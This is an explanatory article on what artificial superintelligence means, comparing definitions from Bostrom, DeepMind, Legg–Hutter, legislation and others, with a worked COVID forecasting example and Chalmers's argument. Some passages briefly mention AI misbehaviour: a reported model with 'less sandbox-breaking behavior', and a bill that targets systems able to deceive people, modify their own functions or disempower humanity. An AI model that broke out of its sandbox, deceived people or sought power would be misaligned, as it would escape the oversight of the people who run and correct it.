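# Artificial superintelligence: what it means, whether it can be achieved, and why pandemic tools use narrower AI

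## How do AI systems learn, and how are they classed by breadth?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose term for techniques that let machines do things that usually take human intelligence, such as recognising speech, translating or making decisions. Writers often sort AI into three classes by breadth. Narrow AI does one task or a small set of related tasks, however well. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be roughly as capable as a person across most mental tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical form of AI that would far exceed people in nearly every kind of mental work.

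People outside computer science, including those in public health, use these classes to decide what to expect from AI in practice. In *The power of artificial intelligence for managing pandemics*, a primer for public health professionals, McKee, Rosenbacke and Stuckler (2024) doubted that anyone could ever build ASI and expected pandemic work to rely mainly on prediction algorithms like those already familiar from commercial use. Their reasoning is easier to follow with some idea of how machines learn, and a model with one adjustable number can show most of that.

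### Fitting a model to case counts

Most current AI uses machine learning, in which an algorithm extracts the rules for a task from examples, called training data, rather than having programmers write them. In supervised learning, which McKee and colleagues describe as the most common method, each example pairs an input with the right answer, or label. A spam filter learns from emails that people have marked as spam or not spam. A model of house prices learns from the size, location and age of houses whose prices are on record.

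Epidemic counts don't need separate labels, because next week's count is the correct answer for a forecast made this week. The World Health Organization's *Weekly epidemiological update on COVID-19* (2021) reported over 3.1 million new cases worldwide for the first week of November 2021. The next three weekly counts were about 3.3, 3.6 and 3.8 million.

Suppose the model is that next week's count equals this week's count times a fixed number *g*. The four counts give three training examples (3.1 leads to 3.3, 3.3 to 3.6, and 3.6 to 3.8), and training means finding the *g* that makes the errors small. With *g* = 1.00, or no growth, the model falls short by 200,000 to 300,000 cases each time. With *g* = 1.10 it overshoots each time, once by 160,000. The usual criterion is to square the errors and minimise their sum, and for a model this simple a formula gives the answer directly:

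*g* = (3.1 × 3.3 + 3.3 × 3.6 + 3.6 × 3.8) / (3.1² + 3.3² + 3.6²) = 35.79 / 33.46 ≈ 1.07

The best fit is growth of about 7% a week, which brings the model within 70,000 cases of the reported figure on all three examples. The growth rate, *g*, is the model's only parameter.

Data not used in the fitting test the model better than past data, which *g* was set to match. For the week from 29 November to 5 December, the model gives 3.8 × 1.07, or about 4.1 million. *Coronavirus Disease (COVID-19): Weekly Epidemiological Update (7 December 2021)* (2021), a WHO bulletin copied on ReliefWeb, the United Nations' humanitarian information service, puts the actual count at over 4 million. The table continues the test into January, with each forecast equal to the latest reported count multiplied by 1.07.

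| Week | Forecast (millions) | Reported new cases (millions) | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | training data | over 3.1 | WHO |
| 8–14 November | training data | over 3.3 | WHO |
| 15–21 November | training data | nearly 3.6 | WHO |
| 22–28 November | training data | nearly 3.8 | WHO |
| 29 November–5 December | 4.1 | over 4.0 | ReliefWeb |
| 6–12 December | 4.3 | over 4.0 | WHO |
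| 13–19 December | 4.3 | over 4.1 | WHO |
| 20–26 December | 4.4 | just under 5.0 | WHO |
| 27 December–2 January 2022 | 5.3 | just under 9.5 | WHO |
| 3–9 January | 10.2 | over 15 | WHO |

For three weeks the forecasts held up tolerably. They ran a little high in mid-December, when growth stalled and WHO even reported a 5% fall, so the 7% rule was never exact. In Christmas week the model fell short by almost 600,000 cases. The week after that, it missed by more than 4 million. (WHO's published percentages do not always match its rounded counts, presumably because late reports changed the earlier totals.)

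### Distribution shift

The epidemic changed between November and January while the model stayed the same. On 30 November, WHO published details of Omicron, which it had just designated a "variant of concern". *Covid-19*, a news report in the *BMJ* (Taylor, 2022), attributed the record case count at the turn of the year to Omicron. The rise from just under 5 million cases to just under 9.5 million implies a *g* of about 1.9, and the four November counts gave no indication of a value like that.

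Researchers call this distribution shift, which is a change in the world that makes new data differ from the data a model learned from. Refitting the model helps only after the new growth rate appears in the counts. A more elaborate model would have had the same problem if its only training data were those four global totals, which carried almost no information about how fast Omicron spreads.

The shift can also come from how the data are measured. WHO's *COVID-19 Weekly Epidemiological Update* (2023) reported more than 3 million new cases for the last week of 2022, 22% fewer than the week before, and warned that many countries had tested less and reported late over the holidays. That count is close to the one for early November 2021, and the little model would produce much the same forecast from either. But a confirmed case requires a test, so 3 million confirmed cases can reflect quite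 different amounts of infection depending on how many people get tested.

### Learning without a list of right answers

Unsupervised learning looks for structure in unlabelled data, for instance by grouping patients with similar health records. Reinforcement learning suits problems that involve choosing actions. The system tries an action, receives a reward or a penalty, and gradually learns a policy (a rule for choosing what to do) that collects as much reward as possible over time. McKee and colleagues cite Song and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning to search for movement restrictions that would limit transmission while doing little economic damage. The case-count model could not have done this because it estimates what comes next but cannot compare policies.

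Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, draw on both ideas. Each is a neural network, which passes data through many layers of connected nodes. The strengths of the connections, called weights, correspond to *g* above, but a large network has billions of them and no simple formula gives their best values. Training therefore improves them in small, repeated steps. The model produces an output, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it.

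In the first stage, pre-training, a language model is trained to predict the next piece of text. As with the case counts, nobody has to label the data, because the text that comes next in the document is the right answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training exposes a model to billions or trillions of examples and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one) and more than a billion images. The material came from web pages, licensed collections, printed texts, chats that users had allowed the company to use, and text generated by other AI models.

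To predict text well, a model must learn more than grammar. Continuing a worked chemistry problem correctly, for example, requires something that works like knowledge of chemistry, which is roughly why one training task can produce many abilities. Developers then refine the model with reinforcement learning. In one version, people judge the model's answers and the training rewards those they prefer. In another, which suits mathematics and computer code, the reward depends on whether the answer passes a check. Developers have also trained models to write out intermediate steps before answering, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits these "reasoning systems" with large gains on difficult problems.

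### Predictive systems, general-purpose models and agents

These methods produce different kinds of systems. A predictive system estimates a defined quantity from data, such as the number of patients a hospital will admit next week. The case-count model is a very small example. A general-purpose model, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, handles many kinds of tasks without being rebuilt for each one. Given the same hospital's records, it could write the code for a forecast, explain the result to a manager or draft a notice to staff.

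An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions toward a goal, often using software tools. In the hospital example, it might download the latest counts, run the forecasting code, detect that a file is missing, find it, and send the finished report. Most current agents consist of a general-purpose model plus scaffolding, which is software that gives the model a memory, a web browser or control of a computer. Some agents direct other AI systems. For example, Goel reported in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, can hand simpler tasks to smaller models.

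The word "agent" describes how a system operates, so an agent can be narrow or broad. For example, a program that has learned to play a single video game by reinforcement learning is a narrow agent.

### The three classes in the McKee primer

McKee and colleagues take their three classes from a 2020 book by R. Girasa and call the scheme one of the most parsimonious available. They describe narrow AI as performing a discrete task or a closely related set of tasks and being unable to apply its skills outside that domain. Their examples include Apple's voice assistant Siri, the recommendation algorithms of Netflix and Spotify, image recognition and self-driving cars.

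The primer also classes large language models as narrow AI, describing them as systems that learn languages from statistical associations within texts. As an example, it cites Roivainen, who gave ChatGPT an IQ test. ChatGPT scored 155 but could not answer "who is the father of Sebastian's children?", which the primer treats as a failure of reasoning.

McKee and colleagues write that AGI began as the idea of replicating human cognitive abilities, so that a machine could understand, learn and apply knowledge across many tasks much as a person does. In their view, that idea has given way to a recognition that biological and artificial intelligence are fundamentally different. Machines lack intuition, self-awareness and any moral judgement beyond what programmers put in, but they process large amounts of data far faster than people. McKee and colleagues add that it is unclear how to tell whether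 a machine has reached AGI. Proposed tests range from the Turing Test, which a machine passes if a person conversing with it cannot tell it from a human, to the Coffee Test, in which a machine has to enter a house, find what it needs and make coffee.

The primer covers ASI more briefly than the other two classes. It describes a hypothetical future in which machines surpass human intelligence in creativity, problem-solving and emotional intelligence (other writers define ASI differently), but says "it is questionable whether it can ever be achieved". From this doubt, it concludes that "for now" the main applications of AI to pandemic management will run on predictive algorithms similar to those that Netflix and Apple currently use.

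Netflix's algorithms use records of what viewers have watched to estimate what a viewer will want to watch next. The pandemic tools in the primer estimate where an outbreak is likely or how demand for supplies will change. McKee and colleagues note that a poor shopping recommendation does little harm, while a wrong decision in an emergency can lead to many deaths. Retailers also collect vast amounts of data on their customers in real time, whereas a pandemic is largely "uncharted territory". McKee and colleagues also describe pandemic uses of AI beyond forecasting, such as language models that write health messages and chatbots that might take on the simplest tasks when health workers are scarce.

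General-purpose models have changed considerably since the primer appeared in October 2024. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 agents over eight days to build a working prototype of an operating system, and that it designed three working electronic devices. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the same model solved two open problems in theoretical physics, one of them largely on its own.

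A model that can work across many domains is hard to call narrow. Breadth alone does not make it superintelligent, though, because artificial superintelligence (ASI) would have to be far ahead of people at nearly everything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose evidence stops at December 2025, describes leading systems as "jagged" because they excelled at some hard tasks and failed at easier ones, such as counting the objects in a picture. Some of those failures may since have gone, but a very broad system can still be uneven. The general-purpose models of December 2026 fall somewhere in the wide range between narrow AI and ASI.

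## Which definitions of artificial superintelligence are in use?

How far the models of December 2026 still are from artificial superintelligence depends on the definition, and the same model can meet one definition in current use while falling far short of another. Some definitions compare the machine with a typical adult, and others with the best expert in each field. A group at Google DeepMind, one of the largest AI laboratories, compares it with an organisation of tens of thousands of experts. Definitions also differ in how many kinds of mental work they cover and by how much the machine must outperform the people it is compared with.

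### From Good to Bostrom

The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote the best-known early definition in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). His machine would far "surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever", a line quoted in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. It would have to beat the best mathematician at mathematics and the best novelist at novels, but Good did not require it to outdo groups of people such as a university or a government. He also counted designing machines as an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one. That step has since attracted more interest than the definition itself.

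The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "superintelligence" its usual modern meaning. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he described an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. A machine that proved theorems better than anyone alive would not meet this definition if it could not calm a frightened patient or judge which problem was worth working on. The primer by McKee and colleagues describes ASI in similar terms, including creativity and emotional intelligence.

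In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom shortened the definition to any intellect that greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest. Business Today used this version when the word came into the news in autumn 2026. It omits the earlier list of skills and the phrase "best human brains", so it is unclear whether the comparison is with ordinary people or with the most able. "Greatly" and "virtually all" are also imprecise. Still, the definition is precise enough to settle some cases. For example, Bostrom says the chess program Deep Fritz is not a superintelligence because it is clever only at chess. He left open what a superintelligence would be made of and whether it would have conscious experience.

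### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes three ways in which an intellect could be far ahead of human minds. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom imagines a simulated brain that runs 10,000 times faster than a biological one. It could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, since four years of work would take it about three and a half hours. The thesis need not be better than one a good human student could write.

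A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. Companies and scientific communities already pool intelligence on a smaller scale. They do best on problems that split into parts people can work on separately, such as Bostrom's examples of building a space shuttle and running a hamburger franchise. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. The difference is roughly like that between people and other animals, and extra time or staff would not make up for it.

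These forms help readers interpret reports about current systems. When Claude Fable 5.2 built its prototype operating system with a large team of agents, much of the achievement came from the agents' speed and number. The project is weaker evidence of quality, because a large team of human programmers could have built the same system in more time.

Existing companies do not qualify as superintelligences under either of Bostrom's definitions. In 1998 he excluded them because they are not intellects and do many things worse than a single brain does. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". In his 2014 book, a collective superintelligence must far outperform existing cognitive systems, which include today's companies.

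### Performance and generality on separate scales

Much confusion about ASI comes from treating "better than people" and "better than people at everything" as the same property. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2024), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind separate the two by rating a system's performance on one scale and its generality on another. The performance scale compares the system with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English writing is compared with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. The generality scale has two values, narrow and general, where "general" means covering a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

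| Performance level | Threshold | Narrow examples (2024) | General examples (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT and similar chatbots |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri and other voice assistants | none yet |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, image generators | none yet |
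| 4. Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5. Superhuman | better than every person | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none yet (this cell is ASI) |

Deep Blue and Stockfish play chess, and AlphaGo plays the board game Go. AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. On this grid, AlphaFold is both superhuman and narrow. Large language models are in the general column, though they were at its lowest level in 2024. The McKee primer of the same year put them in the narrow class with Siri. Its three classes have no place for a system that is broad but mediocre, which is a fair description of the chatbots of 2023.

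A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most tasks, so a "competent" one may already be superhuman at some things. The grid's top level, level 5, is less demanding than Bostrom's definition in one respect, because it would include a system only slightly better than the best person at each task, which would hardly "greatly exceed" human performance.

### The Legg–Hutter measure

All of these definitions use people as the yardstick. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure in 2007 that does not mention people at all. In words, intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In symbols, the score of an agent π is:

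Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

An environment, μ, is anything that responds to the agent's actions and gives rewards, such as a game of noughts and crosses against a fixed opponent with a reward for winning. E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward agent π can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ), the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that reproduces it. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count more. Υ (upsilon) is the weighted sum of the agent's expected rewards across all environments in E.

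Suppose there are only three environments, whose shortest programs are 1, 2 and 3 bits long. Their weights are then 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist that scores 1 in the third environment and 0 elsewhere gets 1/8 × 1 = 0.125. A generalist that scores 0.6 in all three gets (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8) × 0.6 = 0.525, more than four times as much, although it is not the best possible agent in any of them.

| Agent | Environment 1 (weight 1/2) | Environment 2 (weight 1/4) | Environment 3 (weight 1/8) | Total |
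|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in environment 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Specialist in environment 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Generalist | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.525 |
| Perfect agent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.875 |

The specialist in environment 1 scores nearly as high as the generalist because the measure rewards success in simple environments, which carry most of the weight, rather than breadth as such. An environment whose shortest program is 1,000 bits long has a weight of about 10^−301, and a game of chess against a competent opponent very likely needs a longer program. Tasks people care about, such as chess, protein folding and epidemic forecasting, would therefore each contribute almost nothing to the score. Such tasks would add up to a significant score only if an agent did well on a vast number of them.

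Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no algorithm can find the shortest program for every environment. The value of K also depends on the programming language. The measure is more useful as a theoretical reference point, which is how *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses it. Legg and Hutter are among the paper's fourteen authors. Based on the measure, the paper argues that intelligence lies on a continuum, with no natural step at the human level. At the far end is AIXI, a theoretical agent that by definition gets the highest possible score. AIXI is incomputable, so real machines can only approach it.

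### Google DeepMind's bar

Genewein and colleagues place the threshold for superintelligence very high on a continuum of capability. They define AGI as a system that performs at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, which corresponds to "competent" on the Morris scale, though they expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks already. ASI must outperform large, well-coordinated groups of experts on virtually all tasks and in all domains of human activity. They say this excludes AlphaFold and AlphaGo.

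Genewein and colleagues also say that an ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of expert-level people who work together on a single problem for ten years, and that it should need less time than they do, "say by a factor of 10 or more". If the group had 20,000 experts, they would put in 200,000 person-years, or about 5,000 40-year careers, and the ASI would have to do better within a year.

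The imagined experts have only the technology, textbooks and other cultural products of 2010. This limit addresses a problem with any definition that compares ASI with people. The human standard rises as people acquire better tools, and in the extreme case a group could meet any challenge by building an ASI and giving it the problem. Experts starting from 2010 could not build one in ten years.

The DeepMind group considered another definition, under which a system is an ASI if help from a large group of people would not improve its performance. That could be a much higher bar, since people with AI assistance might keep contributing for a long time. The definition also makes it easy to assume, wrongly, that people would have no role, when somebody would still have to decide which outputs were worth having. A system at expert level in nearly everything, but no higher, would fall between the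 group's definitions of AGI and ASI. A single ASI might consist of millions of copies of a model working in parallel, much like Bostrom's collective form.

Nobody can run this test directly, because no laboratory can hire 20,000 experts, confine them to 2010 technology and wait ten years. The best available substitute is to look at problems that whole research fields have already worked on for a decade or more. Genewein and colleagues list several recent AI results of roughly this kind, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow. These results suggest that AI may already pass the test on some individual problems, but that is not enough to meet the standard, which covers virtually all human activity.

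### Where AGI stops and ASI starts

Definitions of AGI vary at least as much, and some overlap with definitions of ASI. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, defines AGI in its *Policymakers Guide to AI* (2025) as a system that can outperform humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has more than 71,000 signatures, is about systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The only differences in meaning are "significantly" and "all humans". The statement calls for a prohibition on developing such systems until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely.

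"All humans" can mean each person separately or everyone together. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, told CBS News that AI smarter than all 8 billion people combined "would certainly count". He was giving a clear case rather than the minimum, so "all humans" could still mean each person separately, which would set a much lower bar than the DeepMind group's definition.

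Other definitions of AGI refer to paid work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, uses AGI to mean systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The founding charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has a similar definition. Defining AGI this way leaves out mental activities that nobody pays for and includes physical work unless it is explicitly excluded.

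The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. Sarma and colleagues discuss a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. AI has advanced so fast since then that neither date is much use as a forecast now, but the 69-year gap is still informative. Some of it reflects a real difference, since automation requires employers to adopt the machines as well as engineers to build them. But different wordings of the same question also moved the estimates by ten to fifteen years. Definitions do not explain all the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training often draw very different conclusions from the same data.

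### A proposed ban and its definition

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a ban on ASI, with sentences of up to 20 years for people who break it, so a loose definition could decide who goes to prison. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary they published on 3 September 2026, defines ASI in two alternative ways. The first covers systems whose cognitive abilities "match or exceed" those of people across a broad range of tasks or domains, along with systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The second covers systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity.

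"Match or exceed" is a much lower bar than Bostrom's or the DeepMind group's. A system could meet it by equalling people across a broad range of tasks, even if that range left out many others. The summary also does not specify which humans to compare with. A separate Senate bill that appears on congress.wiki defines AGI in almost the same words, "match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", so what counts as general intelligence under that bill would be superintelligence under the other.

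This wording might have outlawed products already on sale. On the day the summary came out, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If Brockman was right and the definition means "matches people at most mental tasks", Astra would have been an illegal superintelligence on 3 September. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, would presumably disagree, since she told CBS News the same month that current systems were "nowhere near" matching people's general capabilities. To decide between them, a court would need to know what counts as "a broad range of tasks".

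By the time Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill on 23 September, the wording had changed so that equalling human performance was no longer enough. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, the bill now defines a superintelligence as an AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains", or one that could destroy or disempower humanity. This definition is still easier to meet than the Future of Life Institute's, because it requires "most" rather than "essentially all" and sets no minimum margin.

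The second half of the definition concerns danger, which sets it apart from every other definition here. A system could be capable of overthrowing a government and still be a poor novelist or teacher. The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design biological weapons, to deceive people or to modify their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A fairly narrow system could have one of those characteristics. The sponsors evidently want to stop certain dangers, and "superintelligence" is an imperfect label for that because it describes how capable a system is compared with people.

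### "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI

President Donald Trump has meanwhile adopted "Super Intelligence" as a new name for AI, whether or not the AI outperforms people. He told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake. A week later he signed an executive order that tells US federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". The order's text is in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*.

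The order adopts the definition of AI already in federal law. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* quotes a version of it, in which AI is a machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives that people set. Netflix's recommendation system clearly qualifies, and the one-parameter model of weekly Covid-19 cases might too, if a health agency ran it on a computer and acted on the result.

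The order gave officials 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a federal definition that better reflects the abilities of frontier systems, so the official meaning may change. Trump also wants the term used outside government. In late November he said the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make it mandatory, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), though neither the White House nor the commission gave details. For now, a US agency that announces a "Super Intelligence" tool for predicting hospital admissions may mean ordinary forecasting software.

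### Are people general?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) object to the word "general" in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, arguing that human intelligence is not general and so cannot serve as the model of generality. They say that evolution fitted people for particular tasks that mattered for survival, and that people mistake these for the full range of possible tasks because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, is one of the paper's four authors.

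Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever. He is far better than other people, but a program on an ordinary computer can easily beat him. They conclude that people in general are bad at chess and that Carlsen is good only by human standards. The example is a reply to the argument that people are general because they can specialise in anything. Carlsen has specialised in chess about as far as a person can, and he still plays far below the level that is possible.

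Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, they argued that the brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, and could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that can carry out any step-by-step procedure. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems.

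Both sides can be right because they are describing different things. A patient person with pencil and paper could follow a chess engine's program and arrive at exactly the engine's move. But an engine can examine 10 million positions in a second. A person working without sleep at one minute per position would need 19 years to do the same work for a single move. That person can play like the engine in an idealised sense, but not in an actual game.

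The limits that matter for definitions of ASI are practical ones, because every serious definition compares what machines and people can do in a reasonable amount of time. This supports Goldfeder and colleagues on the facts, but it weakens the definitions less than they suppose. Bostrom's definition refers to "domains of interest", and the DeepMind group's refers to human activity. Neither requires people to be general in any mathematical sense, and both could use "broad" instead of "general" without losing anything.

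The objection is more serious for tasks that people cannot do at all. Goldfeder and colleagues mention echolocation, which many animals use to find their way. People also cannot look at a long protein sequence and see its folded shape. In such domains, any machine that works is "superhuman", even if it works badly. Comparing the machine with people doesn't show how good it is, so it has to be judged by how well it does the task.

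### Can anyone measure it?

Goldfeder and colleagues say that a useful definition must be feasible, internally consistent and possible to assess, and that every popular definition of AGI fails at least one of these conditions. They consider definitions based on human abilities inconsistent, because those definitions treat human abilities as general when they are not. They reject the Legg–Hutter measure as infeasible, since no system with finite resources could do well in every computable environment. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no algorithm beats all others when averaged over every possible problem. That theorem gives all problems equal weight, which Legg and Hutter do not, so it is weaker support than it appears, but the argument about finite resources does not depend on it.

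Their third condition, that one must be able to assess progress, is the hardest to meet. A definition based on what a system can do requires a list of tasks, and the list for "virtually all domains" never ends. Goldfeder and colleagues prefer to measure how quickly a system learns something new. They propose the term "superhuman adaptable intelligence" for a system that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and can also do tasks that people can't. They expect specialised systems to be the way to achieve this. The scope is similar to that of Bostrom's superintelligence, but their system has to be able to learn the tasks, whereas Bostrom's would already do them well.

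Learning speed does not remove the difficulty, because a system may learn some things quickly and others slowly. Suppose one model scores 0.9 in mathematics and 0.3 in dealing with people, while another scores 0.6 in both. They tie if the two abilities are weighted equally, but someone choosing a research assistant would prefer the first and someone staffing a hospital helpline would prefer the second. Any single number for intelligence depends on a decision about which abilities matter. The powers of two in the Legg–Hutter formula reflect such a decision. When capabilities are very uneven, that decision can determine the result.

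The choice of weights matters only for systems that are ahead of people at some things and behind at others, as the leading systems have been so far. If a machine were well ahead of people at everything on every reasonable list, it would count as superintelligent whatever the weights. Critics of the whole idea therefore go too far when they take the weighting problem to show that "superintelligence" is not a measurable property.

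### Four definitions applied

The table applies four of the definitions to four cases. A chess engine and AlphaFold meet none of them, because all four require some kind of breadth. A large company also fits the definitions poorly, partly because it is not an AI system. The DeepMind group also mentions large corporations when describing the size of its imagined team of experts, so a company is closer to its standard of comparison than to a candidate for superintelligence.

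The definitions differ in how they classify general-purpose models. Claude Fable 5.2 can work in many domains and outperforms most people in some of them. Under the wording of 3 September, that may count as superintelligence. Bostrom's definition also requires the model to far exceed people in areas such as creativity and social skill. On the Morris scale, the model belongs in the general column, but its level depends on how well it does on most tasks rather than on its best ones.

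| System | Bostrom (2014) | Morris and colleagues (2024) | Genewein and colleagues | Sanders and Casar, 3 September wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | No, one domain only | Superhuman but narrow, so not ASI | No, one domain only | No, too narrow |
| AlphaFold | No, one domain only | Superhuman but narrow, so not ASI | No, excluded by name | No, too narrow |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | No, too uneven | General, level open to dispute, below level 5 | No, not ahead of expert groups in virtually all domains | Arguably yes |
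| Large company | No, an existing collective | Not rated, since the grid is for AI | No, closer to the yardstick | No, not an AI system |

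## Could machines surpass human intelligence in principle?

The general-purpose models of 2026 fall short of most definitions of ASI, but a later system might meet them. In their primer, McKee and colleagues questioned whether anyone could ever achieve ASI. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in *The Singularity* (2010) that people could, barring disaster or a decision to stop. Other writers have used complex systems theory, computational complexity and mathematical logic to argue that machines will not even reach the human level.

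### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers divided the argument into premises so that opponents would have to choose which one to deny:

1. Equivalence: people will build AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Extension: if they do, AI more intelligent than any human will follow.
3. Amplification: if that happens, superintelligence will follow.

By superintelligence he means a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His timescales are loose, allowing centuries for equivalence and decades for each later step. Every premise also includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using an ability they have, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a legal ban. The bill that Sanders and Casar proposed would be a defeater, but it would not make the argument wrong, because the argument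 is about what people could build if nothing stopped them.

Chalmers gives two reasons to think AI could match human intelligence. First, the brain seems to be a machine, in the sense that its parts interact according to physical laws. If engineers could simulate those parts closely enough, the simulation would behave roughly as a person does. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster.

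Evolution may have needed enormous luck to produce intelligence, as Chalmers acknowledges. Our existence is poor evidence against this, because we could not ask the question unless intelligence had evolved, however unlikely that was. But luck affects how often evolution produces intelligence, while engineers do not have to wait for the same accidents and can study a working example, the human brain.

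Some philosophers, including John Searle, object that a machine could behave exactly like a person and still understand nothing. Chalmers disagrees, but the objection does not affect his argument here because he measures intelligence by behaviour alone. Current definitions of ASI are also largely based on behaviour. A machine that designed better vaccines than any human team would matter a great deal whether or not it understood what it was doing.

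The argument that human-level AI could be extended beyond human intelligence depends on how people build the first human-level system. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Having children creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce geniuses. Brain simulation has a similar problem, since a perfect copy of an average brain is an average mind. Machine learning looks extendible, because developers can improve the algorithm, add data or train for longer, and nothing about the human level makes those improvements stop working. Chess engines, for example, kept improving after they passed the best human players.

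Amplification rests on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that a more intelligent system is proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. If each generation designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, then after 49 generations the latest system is more than 100 times as intelligent as the first. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%, however many generations follow. Chalmers finds the proportionality thesis plausible, but he regards diminishing returns of this kind as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to his argument.

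These percentages require a single scale of intelligence, which may not exist. Chalmers therefore offers a version that doesn't need one. It requires an ability that can improve itself, such as programming, since better programmers can write programs that are better at programming. Improving that ability must also improve others, such as scientific reasoning. It is unclear how closely abilities are linked in machines, and the uneven capabilities of current models suggest that some will lag far behind.

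Even if amplification, one of the three premises, were false, machines could still surpass every human being by a modest margin. But the argument cannot start without equivalence, which is why the impossibility arguments focus on that premise.

### What digital systems can do that brains cannot

Chalmers wrote before the current generation of AI, and his case for going beyond the human level was fairly abstract. Genewein and colleagues make it more concrete by listing the advantages of digital systems over biological ones. These advantages all grow with computing power. The table shows which of Chalmers's premises each one supports.

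| Advantage | Effect | Premise it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Fast input and output | A model can take in several books in seconds | Amplification, by shortening each round of research |
| Fast internal processing | A model can reason faster or follow more lines of reasoning at once | Amplification; also extension, where more computing gives better answers |
| Large memory | A model can memorise much of the internet and keep far more in view at once than a person can | Extension |
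| Independence from particular hardware | The same system can move to a more powerful computer | Extension |
| Exact copying | One trained system can become thousands, each with the same skills and memories | Amplification, by multiplying the number of AI researchers |
| Shared experience | Copies can pool what they learn directly | Extension |

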